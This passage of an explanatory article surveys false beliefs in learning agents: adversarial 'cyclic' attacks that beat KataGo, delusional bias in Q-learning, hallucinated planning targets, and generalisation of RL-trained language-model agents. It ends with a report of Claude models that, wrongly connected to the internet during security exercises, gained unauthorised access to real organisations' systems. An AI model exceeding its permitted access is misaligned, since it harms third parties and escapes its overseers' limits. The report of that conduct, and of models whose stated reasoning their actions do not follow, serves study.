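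The results conflict with a stronger reading of Silver's lesson, on which enough self-play would remove every serious delusion. When KataGo plays without search, the cyclic adversary easily beats both the strongest version that Wang and colleagues attacked and a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, so the self-play in between did not remove the weakness. The adversary did much worse against an even earlier, weaker version. An expert's review of games from the adversary's training suggests that this version didn't understand the traps any better. It made more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and these often happened to save its stones.

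Wang and colleagues describe a separate study that tested a replica of AlphaZero rather than KataGo. A trained opponent beat the replica in 65 per cent of games when the replica used 800 visits. Programs like AlphaZero can therefore still have exploitable errors, even though AlphaZero scored perfectly on the 100 positions.

Self-play may also explain why such a strong program can miss something so simple. Two strong players test each other in the difficult positions that good play produces, and they seldom reach one where a side has played badly for a hundred moves to build a trap. An amateur doesn't need to have seen that trap before, because counting the liberties of a ring is no harder than counting those of any other group.

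### KataGo in 2026

Wu knew about the cyclic weakness before anyone exploited it consistently. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* on a Go forum, Wu dates its discovery to about 2020 or 2021 and recalls testing Leela Zero, ELF and probably a third program, all of which shared it. Wu had fixed several other weaknesses by hand, which works only when the developer can describe the weakness. For example, KataGo has a separate routine for ladders, long forced chases across the board that Go programs often misread.

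People still use the method to beat strong programs, according to Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a livestream in which Ke said that the best programs now have a known bug. He said researchers had beaten strong programs with very weak ones, and people then found they could do the same by playing chaotically, even after giving the program nine stones. His description closely matches the cyclic attack, though the report doesn't name the program or describe a particular game. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug, which is plausible but untested.

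A more widely reported human victory in 2026 seems to have had nothing to do with rings. 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a July match to KataGo and won the next two. Shin started with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that filled much of the board early, then protected his lead with careful play. The match shows that a top professional can hold a two-stone advantage against KataGo under these conditions, but it is not evidence of a blind spot.

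KataGo has changed since Tseng and colleagues' tests. In 2026, it gained a network based on transformers. In its announcement, *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, says the new network plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. But the network could play ordinary fights better and still misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues' transformer failed on rings, but it was much weaker and had no special training on cyclic positions, so its failure doesn't show that the new network would fail too. A fair test would be to train a new adversary against the new network.

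Researchers still use KataGo as a standard for judging positions. Cerioli and colleagues used its predictions of who would control each part of the board to study professional games from 1980 to 2026, and checked those predictions against Leela Zero's. Both programs have misjudged cyclic groups, so the two could agree about such a group and both be wrong. Cyclic groups are so rare in professional games that this probably made little difference to the results.

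## How do learning and planning produce incompatible beliefs?

Silver's "delusions" could have any cause, but researchers who study learning and planning have traced some false estimates to specific causes. One such cause is a learning rule that bases its estimates on combinations of choices the agent can't make. Some of these errors appear in problems with only two states, where we can follow them step by step.

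### Values that assume impossible choices

DQN's learning rule, Q-learning, uses the highest action value in the next state in its training target, which assumes that the agent will be able to take that action. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) showed that this assumption can fail because a network with a fixed number of weights can't express every combination of choices. The paper calls the resulting error delusional bias.

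For example, suppose two states, A and B, look identical to an agent, and there is no discounting. The agent then has one value for going left and one for going right, and it must make the same choice in both states.

| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | Leads to B, with no reward | Ends with 0 |
| B | Ends with 0 | Ends with 1 |

If training weights both states equally, the value of right settles at (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. Left earns nothing in B. In A, left leads to B, where the highest action value is 0.5, for right, so the value of left settles at (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25.

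Yet every deterministic policy earns 0 from A. An agent that always goes right ends there with no reward, and one that always goes left reaches B, goes left again and also gets no reward. Q-learning credits going left as if the agent could go left in A and then right in B, which it can't do because it can't tell the two states apart. A policy that chose at random would sometimes succeed, but Q-learning evaluates a policy that always takes the highest-valued action.

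The error is harmless here because the agent prefers right, the best fixed choice if it starts in A and B equally often. In a four-state example by Lu and colleagues, the error reduces the agent's reward. The agent starts in state 1 and can stop or go on in each state. Going on leads to the next state or, from state 4, ends the episode with a reward of 2. Stopping in state 1 gives a reward of 0.3, then has a 10 per cent chance of taking the agent to state 4 and otherwise ends the episode. Stopping in any other state ends the episode with no reward.

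Going on every time would earn 2, but the agent can't express that policy. It calculates the value of going on as 0.8w in state 2 and −w in states 3 and 4, where w is an adjustable weight. It always values stopping in states 2 and 3 at 0. It therefore goes on in state 2 only if w is positive and in state 3 only if w is negative, so it can't do both. The best policy it can express is to stop in state 1 and go on if it lands in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average.

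With a weight of −2, the agent would follow this policy, and going on in state 4 would have its correct value of 2. But going on in state 3 would also have a value of 2, which becomes the target for going on in state 2, where the current value is 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6. To raise that value, training has to raise w, which lowers the state 3 value that the target is based on. If the agent acts at random half the time during training, w settles at about −0.235. Going on in state 4 then has a value of 0.235 and stopping there has a value of 0.279, so the agent stops and earns only 0.3 on average.

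Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the best available policy in this example if it skips the updates that rely on incompatible choices. The loss therefore comes from the learning rule, not only from the limits of the approximator. In other examples, the same bias makes the estimates grow without bound. It can also make an agent trained with γ = 0 earn a higher undiscounted return than one trained with γ = 1. The γ = 0 agent ignores all future rewards and doesn't bootstrap, so its values can't depend on impossible later choices.

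### What it costs to remove the bias

Lu and colleagues propose recording the assumptions behind every value. The agent keeps several values for each action, each with an information set that lists the policies for which the value holds. The agent combines two values only if it can express a policy that satisfies both sets of assumptions. In the two-state problem, left would have a value of 0 for an agent committed to going left, and the unjustified 0.25 would disappear.

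The researchers proved that this method finds the best policy the agent can express when it stores its values in tables. They also tested it on small grids where the agent starts in one corner and the largest reward is in the opposite corner. The agent described each state and action by a few random numbers, which limited the policies it could express. The ordinary methods learned policies worth nothing in 9 of 10 trials on a four-by-four grid and in all 10 on a five-by-five grid. The new method came close to the best possible return.

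The exact method is impractical for an agent like DQN. The method uses the network only to decide which policies are allowed, so it gives up the network's ability to generalise values from one state to another. It also has to check repeatedly whether any setting of the weights would produce a given combination of choices. The check is easy for simple linear approximators but NP-hard for deep networks, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

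*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an approximation that needs less computation. DQN calculates each training target as if the agent will take a particular action in the next state. ConQUR adds a penalty if the network then assigns a higher value to any other action in that state. The penalty pushes the network towards the actions used in its targets, but doesn't guarantee that it will choose them.

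They first added only this penalty to DQN and tested it on 19 Atari games. With a fixed penalty strength, it improved the score in 11 games. With the best of five strengths for each game, it improved the score in 16, although choosing the strength after seeing the results favours the method.

The full version of ConQUR also keeps several candidate networks, so it can abandon early choices that turn out badly. The researchers started from trained DQN agents and retrained only their last layers. Across 59 games, the average improvement was 189 per cent, but a few very large gains inflated this figure, including a 35-fold increase in one game. For a fairer comparison, they also tested ConQUR against a group of DQN networks with the same number of candidates and the same extra training, but no penalty. Compared with this group, ConQUR was at least 10 per cent better in 16 games, 1 to 10 per cent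 better in 19, about equal in 16 and worse in 8.

Su and colleagues take these gains as evidence that delusional bias affects real agents. This is plausible because the learned features stayed fixed and only the way the agent combined them changed. But the researchers didn't measure the bias directly, and a penalty that makes a policy more stable could help for other reasons.

Methods that adjust the policy directly may avoid the problem, because they evaluate policies that the network can express. *PC-PG* (2020) gives an example where the agent's assumptions hold in only part of the environment, and proves that its policy gradient method comes close to a guaranteed return there. It argues that Q-learning has no such guarantee in this example, because errors from the rest of the environment can spread through bootstrapping.

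### When a learned model and learned values disagree

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic disagreed about the end wall, but their outputs did not describe the same quantity. An agent that learns a model of its environment can make a stricter comparison, because it has several ways to estimate the value of one state. It can take the value network's estimate directly, or use the model to look k steps ahead, add up the predicted rewards and then use the value network's estimate for the state it expects to reach:

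vₖ(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv(sₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the predicted rewards, sₖ is the predicted state after k steps, and v is the value network's estimate. With k = 0, the formula gives the value network's estimate for s. If the model and the values are both correct, the formula's expected result is the same for every k.

In the corridor from A to B to C, for instance, the value of A is 9 whether the agent looks zero, one or two steps ahead. Suppose the agent now meets a new state, D. Its value network gives D a value of 4, but its model predicts that D leads to B without a reward. Looking one or two steps ahead then gives 0.9 × 10 = 9. The three estimates are 4, 9 and 9, so at least one part of the agent is wrong about D.

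*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) measures this disagreement by the standard deviation of the estimates, which is about 2.4 for D. Training fits the model and the value network to the same experience, so they tend to agree about familiar states but may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Estimates that look further ahead rely more on the model and less on the value network, so such a disagreement spreads the estimates out. A large spread can therefore indicate that a state is unfamiliar. Other methods get a similar signal by training several networks and comparing them, but this one needs only the model and value network the agent already has.

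The researchers tested the idea on five Procgen games with Muesli, an agent whose model resembles MuZero's. After 100 million frames of training, the spread was low on training levels, regardless of how many there were, and higher on new levels. Agents trained on more levels had a smaller spread on new levels and scored higher there. These results are averages over many levels, so they don't show how well the spread predicts failure on a particular level.

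The spread can also guide exploration. Filos and colleagues trained the agent Dreamer to make a simulated robot walk, and made the task harder by replacing every reward below a threshold with 0. One variant chose actions by planning with the average of the value estimates. Another added the spread to the average, so it favoured states where the estimates disagreed. The table gives average scores out of 1,000 over three training runs.

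| Method | No threshold | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer without this planning | 1,000 | 720 | 570 | 80 |
| Average of estimates | 1,000 | 860 | 690 | 210 |
| Average plus spread | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Average plus spread, from separate value networks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |

Comparing the second and third rows is the fairest test of the spread, because both variants plan. The spread clearly helped at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 the results varied too much between runs to tell whether it did. The spread also performed about as well as training separate value networks, which takes more compute.

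An agent can use the same signal to act cautiously. When the researchers made movement in a small grid more random after training, a policy that avoided states with a large spread coped well.

### Does forced agreement remove a warning?

In *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) train an agent's model and values to agree. Dyna, an older method, simulates experience with a learned model and adjusts only the agent's values to fit it. Farquhar and colleagues adjust both the model and the values. Their agents also learn from real experience, since a model and values could otherwise agree with each other without matching the environment.

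The result depends on how training removes the disagreement. A Muesli agent did badly on Sokoban and Atari games when training adjusted every part of the equation at once. The researchers suspect the agent had drifted towards a trivial solution, such as predicting no reward and a value of 0 everywhere.

The most successful version treats the later part of the estimate as fixed. It adjusts the earlier value and the predicted states that lead to it, but not the predicted rewards. In the first deep learning test, the agent learned faster in all but one environment. It also had a modestly higher median score across 57 Atari games and played better Go on a nine-by-nine board.

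Training a model and values to agree can also spread errors between them. In problems with small tables of values, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the model's initial reward estimates. As the noise increased, the benefit of their method shrank faster than Dyna's. Under Dyna, wrong reward estimates corrupt only the values. When training adjusts both the model and the values, wrong reward estimates can also corrupt the model's predictions of the next state, which further corrupt the values.

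Training a model and value estimates to agree could therefore make their disagreement a less reliable sign of an unfamiliar state, which is how Filos and colleagues use it. If the model and value estimates make the same mistake about an unfamiliar state, they will disagree little and the agent will seem to know the state well. Filos and colleagues prefer to reduce disagreement indirectly, by sending the agent to collect real experience where the disagreement is large.

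Training the model and values to agree may not remove the warning completely. Dreamer learns its values only from simulated experience, so its training already pushes them to agree with the model, yet the spread still helped it explore. Forced agreement applies only to sequences the agent imagines during training, and the model and values could still disagree elsewhere. A smaller spread is also harmless if the estimates have become more accurate. Neither paper measures whether the spread still predicts errors after this kind of training. One could test this by training the same agent with and without forced agreement, then comparing the spread with the actual error in value on new levels.

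### Planning through states that cannot occur

Even a small error in a model can produce a state that doesn't exist. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) propose that the values of these invented states can corrupt the values of real ones (*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*).

In the corridor, suppose a model wrongly predicts that moving from A leads to X, a state that can't occur. The value network still produces a number for X, say 50, which the agent can't correct because it can never visit X. Dyna then moves the estimate for A towards 0.9 × 50 = 45, although the correct value is 9. Real moves from A pull the estimate back down, but each simulated one pushes it up again.

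One remedy is to run the model backwards. Starting from a real state, the model predicts states that might have come before it, and the agent updates the values of those earlier states using the value of the real one. An invented state may still get a meaningless value, but the agent no longer uses that value to update real states.

The researchers compared four versions of Dyna, which ran the model forwards or backwards and updated values over one step or several. In an environment built to expose the problem, only the version that ran backwards over several steps coped with an imperfect model. The same pattern appeared in three standard test problems. These results support their explanation, but multi-step updates can also help an agent work out which actions led to a reward, so the gains in the standard problems may not come entirely from avoiding invented values.

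Other planning agents use a generator, a learned network that proposes states worth aiming for. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) sort these targets by whether the agent can reach them. In their test game, an agent crosses a grid with deadly lava to collect a sword and a shield, then defeats a monster. The agent can't drop either item after picking it up.

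| Target | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A safe square further along the route | The agent thinks it is unreachable and takes a riskier route |
| Never possible | A picture of the game with no player in it | The agent thinks it is a good target and plans to reach it |
| Real but unreachable from here | Having no sword, when the agent already has one | The agent thinks it is a good target and plans to reach it |

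A target of the last kind is easy to mistake for a reachable one, because the state is real and the agent may have been in it a moment ago. Zhao and colleagues use the term "hallucinations" for both kinds of unreachable target.

The generator in these experiments proposed impossible states about 3 per cent of the time and real but unreachable ones about 5 per cent of the time. The more targets a plan has, the more likely it is to include one of these. If each target independently had an 8 per cent chance of being unreachable, the chance of at least one in a five-target plan would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34 per cent. A planner that looks for the shortest route may also favour unreachable targets, because they can look like shortcuts.

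Zhao and colleagues add a feasibility evaluator, a separate network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target g from a state s. It learns by a rule much like temporal difference learning:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

where s′ is the next state. The distance D is 0 when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends first. If the agent never reaches a target, each update adds another step, and the estimate keeps rising. The evaluator predicts a probability for each number of steps, so the agent can also ask how likely it is to arrive within a time limit. It rejects a target that it probably can't reach.

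Choosing the evaluator's training examples is difficult. A common method takes a state that the agent reached later in an episode and treats it as if it had been the target. These examples contain only targets that the agent reached, so an evaluator trained on them alone gets no evidence that some targets are impossible. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half of their targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator's proposals. Targets from other episodes help the evaluator learn, for instance, that an agent with only a sword can't reach a state in which it has only a shield.

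The researchers added the evaluator to Skipper, an agent that plans a route through a set of proposed targets. They trained it on 50 layouts of the sword-and-shield game and tested it on 80 new layouts in each of 20 training runs. Some of the new layouts had more lava than the training layouts and some had less. With the evaluator, Skipper made far fewer plans with unreachable targets and completed more of the unseen tasks. LEAP, an agent that plans a chain of targets, also improved on new layouts of a simpler game without the sword and shield.

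The evaluator also made Dyna's values more accurate and raised its scores, although this test used the training layouts. Earlier work had shown that Dyna improves if a perfect checker discards updates based on invented states. Zhao and colleagues replaced the perfect checker with their evaluator, which rejected simulated states that the agent couldn't reach in one step.

All these experiments used small grids, where the researchers could calculate which states were reachable. They also adapted the method to a version of Dreamer but lacked the computing power to obtain results. The evaluator is a learned network, so it may misjudge targets very different from its training examples.

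### Treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also be a sequence model that trains on records of an expert's actions and observations, then takes the actions it predicts the expert would take. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such an agent can mistakenly treat its own guesses as evidence.

In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. If the prize is equally often in each box, the model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

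Now the model has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. In the records, the prize was always there when box 1 was opened. The model therefore predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the correct probability is one half. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, and later work calls it an auto-suggestive delusion.

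The expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was. The model's choice is not, because the model didn't know. The two calculations differ by one term. If θ is the location of the prize, a is the chosen box and o is what the agent finds inside, the model's belief after opening the box is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term treats the choice as evidence about the location. The correct calculation leaves it out:

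P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The word "do" marks the action as an intervention, meaning the agent set it. Under this calculation, both locations remain equally likely before the agent looks inside.

The difference matters most when the guess is wrong. If the agent opens box 1 and finds a frog, the correct calculation shows that the prize is in box 2. But the expert never opened the wrong box in the records, so the first calculation gives both locations a probability of 0 and the agent can't learn from its mistake.

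This problem doesn't arise when the model has all the information the expert used to decide. It may also be minor if the observations contain enough information to infer what the expert knew. Standard reinforcement learning avoids this error because it treats actions as set by the agent and learns from what follows. But a sequence model can't apply this correction from the records alone, because it also needs information about which hidden facts influenced the expert's choices.

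### Expecting a less capable future self

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related error that can occur even when nothing is hidden. It studies models that learn from players of mixed ability. Users can get such a model to play well by having it predict the actions of players who went on to succeed.

In one example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the later choices. Any other sequence loses. The best plan is to choose three diamonds.

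Suppose the model has learned from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those choose two more, so one player in eight wins that way. The other half start with a heart, and half of those win, which is one player in four. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model chooses a heart first two-thirds of the time when it imitates winners.

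Yet after a first diamond, the model would always choose two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Its first choice is based on a diamond leading to victory only a quarter of the time, even though its own later choices would make victory certain. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its first card as if a less competent player would choose the rest, so it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. It wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, although it could win all of them.

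The researchers propose training the model again on its own games. If it keeps only the games it wins, the first round raises the share of games that start with a diamond from one-third to one-half, the second to two-thirds, and the third to four-fifths. They prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in games of this general kind, provided the original players sometimes tried every action in every state.

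They tested the remedy on noughts and crosses. A model first learned from all 255,168 possible games, then tried to win against an opponent that moved at random. It averaged 0.71 when it moved first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83, but their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts that incoherence will vanish only after many rounds, so this result doesn't contradict the proof, but it leaves open whether greater coherence caused the improvement.

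### Which of these errors would more data cure?

More data would not remove delusional bias. In the two-state example, Q-learning reaches the values 0.5 and 0.25 even with unlimited experience. A network that could distinguish A from B would solve that problem, but Lu and colleagues point out that any network of fixed size will have some combination of choices it can't express. They don't show that those combinations matter in practice, so a larger network may still help with a particular task.

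Of these errors, disagreement between a model and its values is the one more data reduces most directly. In the Procgen experiments, this disagreement shrank as the number of training levels grew. It should disappear with enough varied experience, if the networks can represent the correct answers and training finds them.

Invented states are harder to handle, because an agent can't collect experience of a state that doesn't exist. More experience may improve the model or generator, but Zhao and colleagues expect some hallucinations to remain. Their evaluator learned to recognise unreachable targets partly by comparing states the agent had already stored from different episodes, so the way an agent uses its data can matter as much as the amount.

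The sequence models' errors depend on the source of their data, so more data from the same source would not correct them. Another million records of the expert opening the right box would only reinforce the prediction that every choice leads to the prize, and another million games by random players would leave the estimate for the first diamond at one-third. A larger model would not help either, because both models already predict their training data perfectly.

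Training the model on records of its own actions can correct the mistake, because they include what happens when it guesses wrong. Douglas and colleagues showed this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, while the correct settings of the other five change. A model trained on experts who knew the full code expected its own guesses to open the lock. After further training on its own attempts, with failures labelled, their measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, since it still didn't know the five changing settings.

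## Do language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning have the same faults?

A language-model agent is a language model that can act as well as write, for example by searching the web, running a program or giving commands in a text game. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers train these agents in much the same order as the padlock model, which learned first from records of experts and then from its own attempts, but they use far more data.

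### What pretraining changes

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then usually train it to imitate examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or answering a question, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

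Unlike the Atari agents, a language model has learned a great deal about keys, shops and kitchens before reinforcement learning begins. The objection that an agent lacks people's background knowledge is therefore weaker for language-model agents.

A common algorithm for the last stage is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt becomes more probable if it scored above the group's average and less probable if it scored below. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful attempt is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Researchers could compare Leela's value estimates, but GRPO has no critic and so produces none. They have to infer the agent's beliefs from its actions or from what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text is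 convenient evidence, but the actions don't always follow from it.

A fault in an agent could come from any stage of training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) set out to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They pretrained a network on chains of simple symbol substitutions, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers, and it learned to solve problems held out from training. Researchers can seldom isolate the effect this way in commercial models, because they don't know what those models were pretrained on.

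### Training in one environment and testing in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested agents before and after reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train two versions of the open language model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, each in one of five text environments. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions with the help of a search engine. In TextCraft it makes items as in the game *Minecraft*, in ALFWorld it does household tasks, and BabyAI is a simple grid world.

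The researchers then tested every agent in all five environments without further training. The table gives the 7-billion-weight model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts at each task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | – |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
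| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

On average, training added 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in others. For the smaller model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. Transfer to another environment is a harder test than new Procgen levels, because the commands, the feedback and the knowledge required all change. The agents generalised well within a single environment. When the larger model trained only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

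The largest gain in another environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised the WebShop score by 18.48 points. The original model tended to paste the whole shopping instruction into the search box. After training on SearchQA, the agent searched for the important details and picked them out of long pages of results, a skill that both environments reward.

Training on BabyAI cut the larger model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on this list. If so, the list was a shortcut, like the opponent's paddle in Pong. The smaller model's results complicate this explanation, because the same training nearly doubled its WebShop score, from 15.30 to 28.36, and instead cut its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50. Hiding the list during BabyAI training would directly test whether the scores still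 fall without it.

Training on TextCraft first did not protect an agent's WebShop score, which fell from 38.30 to 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training also affected scores. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.63 points higher on TextCraft than one trained in the reverse order. However, agents forgot little of what they had practised. When an agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32.

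The researchers used another language model to sort the agents' failures by type. In WebShop, losing track of the situation or contradicting earlier steps accounted for 4.3 per cent of failures among agents trained there and 21.9 per cent among agents trained elsewhere. In one SearchQA task, the agent trained in ALFWorld kept issuing almost the same search and getting the same results until it failed. The DQN agent in the clothing game similarly repeated its wrong guesses.

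### Fast progress on unfamiliar games

Qwen2.5 is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and developers now train leading models in many environments. ARC-AGI-3 tests such models on simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. ARC Prize verified the result, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

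That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard one, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent, and Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Both scores are far above those of eight months earlier, so the adaptation explains only a small part of the progress. But the same model's score differed by 30 points between the two set-ups, which shows how much a result can depend on the harness, the program that surrounds a model and controls what it sees at each step.

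Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that leading models are still poor at solving new problems by combining familiar skills. In their view, a good harness helps an agent generalise by dividing an unfamiliar task so that each request to the model resembles something from its training. This may explain the 30 points, but they did not study the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups.

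The scores also don't show how much of the progress came from getting better at learning new rules and how much came from practice on similar games.

### Right once or right every time

An agent can master hard problems and still sometimes fail easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family, details such as names or layout change, but the task and its difficulty stay the same.

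The researchers asked 18 models each question six times. They used the results to calculate how often a model would be right on a single try, on four out of four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
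| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged about 86 per cent on the strictest measure. Some decline is inevitable when one mistake in 16 counts as a failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would get all 16 right only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70 per cent, of the time. It actually does so 92.4 per cent of the time, so its mistakes must cluster in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Repeating a question to this model would therefore seldom expose an error, but changing the question slightly often would.

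In 61 to 85 per cent of the families where one of the top 12 models made any mistake, it failed on only one of the four versions of the question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Most failures therefore don't look like a missing ability. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced 11. Some detail of that version evidently affected the models' answers, much as a single filled segment affected the Amidar agent.

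About 8 per cent of the wrong answers look like shortcuts, in which the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Errors in reading images were far more common, at 73 per cent.

More reasoning helped with some errors much more than others. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its score for complete families fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision. More search had a similarly uneven effect on the errors of Stockfish and KataGo.

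These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People working with pen and paper answered the original questions correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, and all four people who tried a family's original question got it right in only 86 of the 136 families. The exam involves no actions or tools, so it tests the models behind the agents. It also can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the errors.

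### Do they act on what they know?

An agent can write correct reasoning and then take an action that contradicts it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) call this the knowing-doing gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They studied it in noughts and crosses and in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payouts. The models also tended to settle too early on the best option they had found, and to repeat whichever action appeared most often in their input.

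If a model writes that the third option is best for this turn and then picks the first, its two outputs conflict about the same choice. This is a clearer inconsistency than the one between the CoinRun agent's actor and critic, which had separate functions. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices, and made them explore more.

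Newer models still sometimes work out the right result and then give a different final answer. Among the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues identified 132 slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of these, the model reached the right result step by step but answered differently. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 slips, so the problem seems to shrink as models improve. But the study used a language model to classify the slips, counted them only among wrong answers, and did not give their overall rate.

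Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, examined what reinforcement learning changes in agents that answer questions by searching. He divided the work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. Each role was performed by either the trained model or the model before reinforcement learning, giving 16 combinations. He measured each role's contribution as the improvement from switching that role to the trained model, averaged over every order in which the four roles could be switched.

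Query writing never accounted for more than 15 per cent of the total gain. In larger models and models that already gave well-formed answers, more of the gain came from extracting the answer and less from reasoning. Part of the benefit of reinforcement learning can therefore come from using the available information better at the last step, which fits the finding that training narrows the knowing-doing gap.

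### A false belief about a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which a mismatch between evidence, stated belief and action had real consequences. During security exercises, Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had actually connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had good reason to believe their instructions at first, so the incidents are relevant here because of how the models treated the evidence against that belief.

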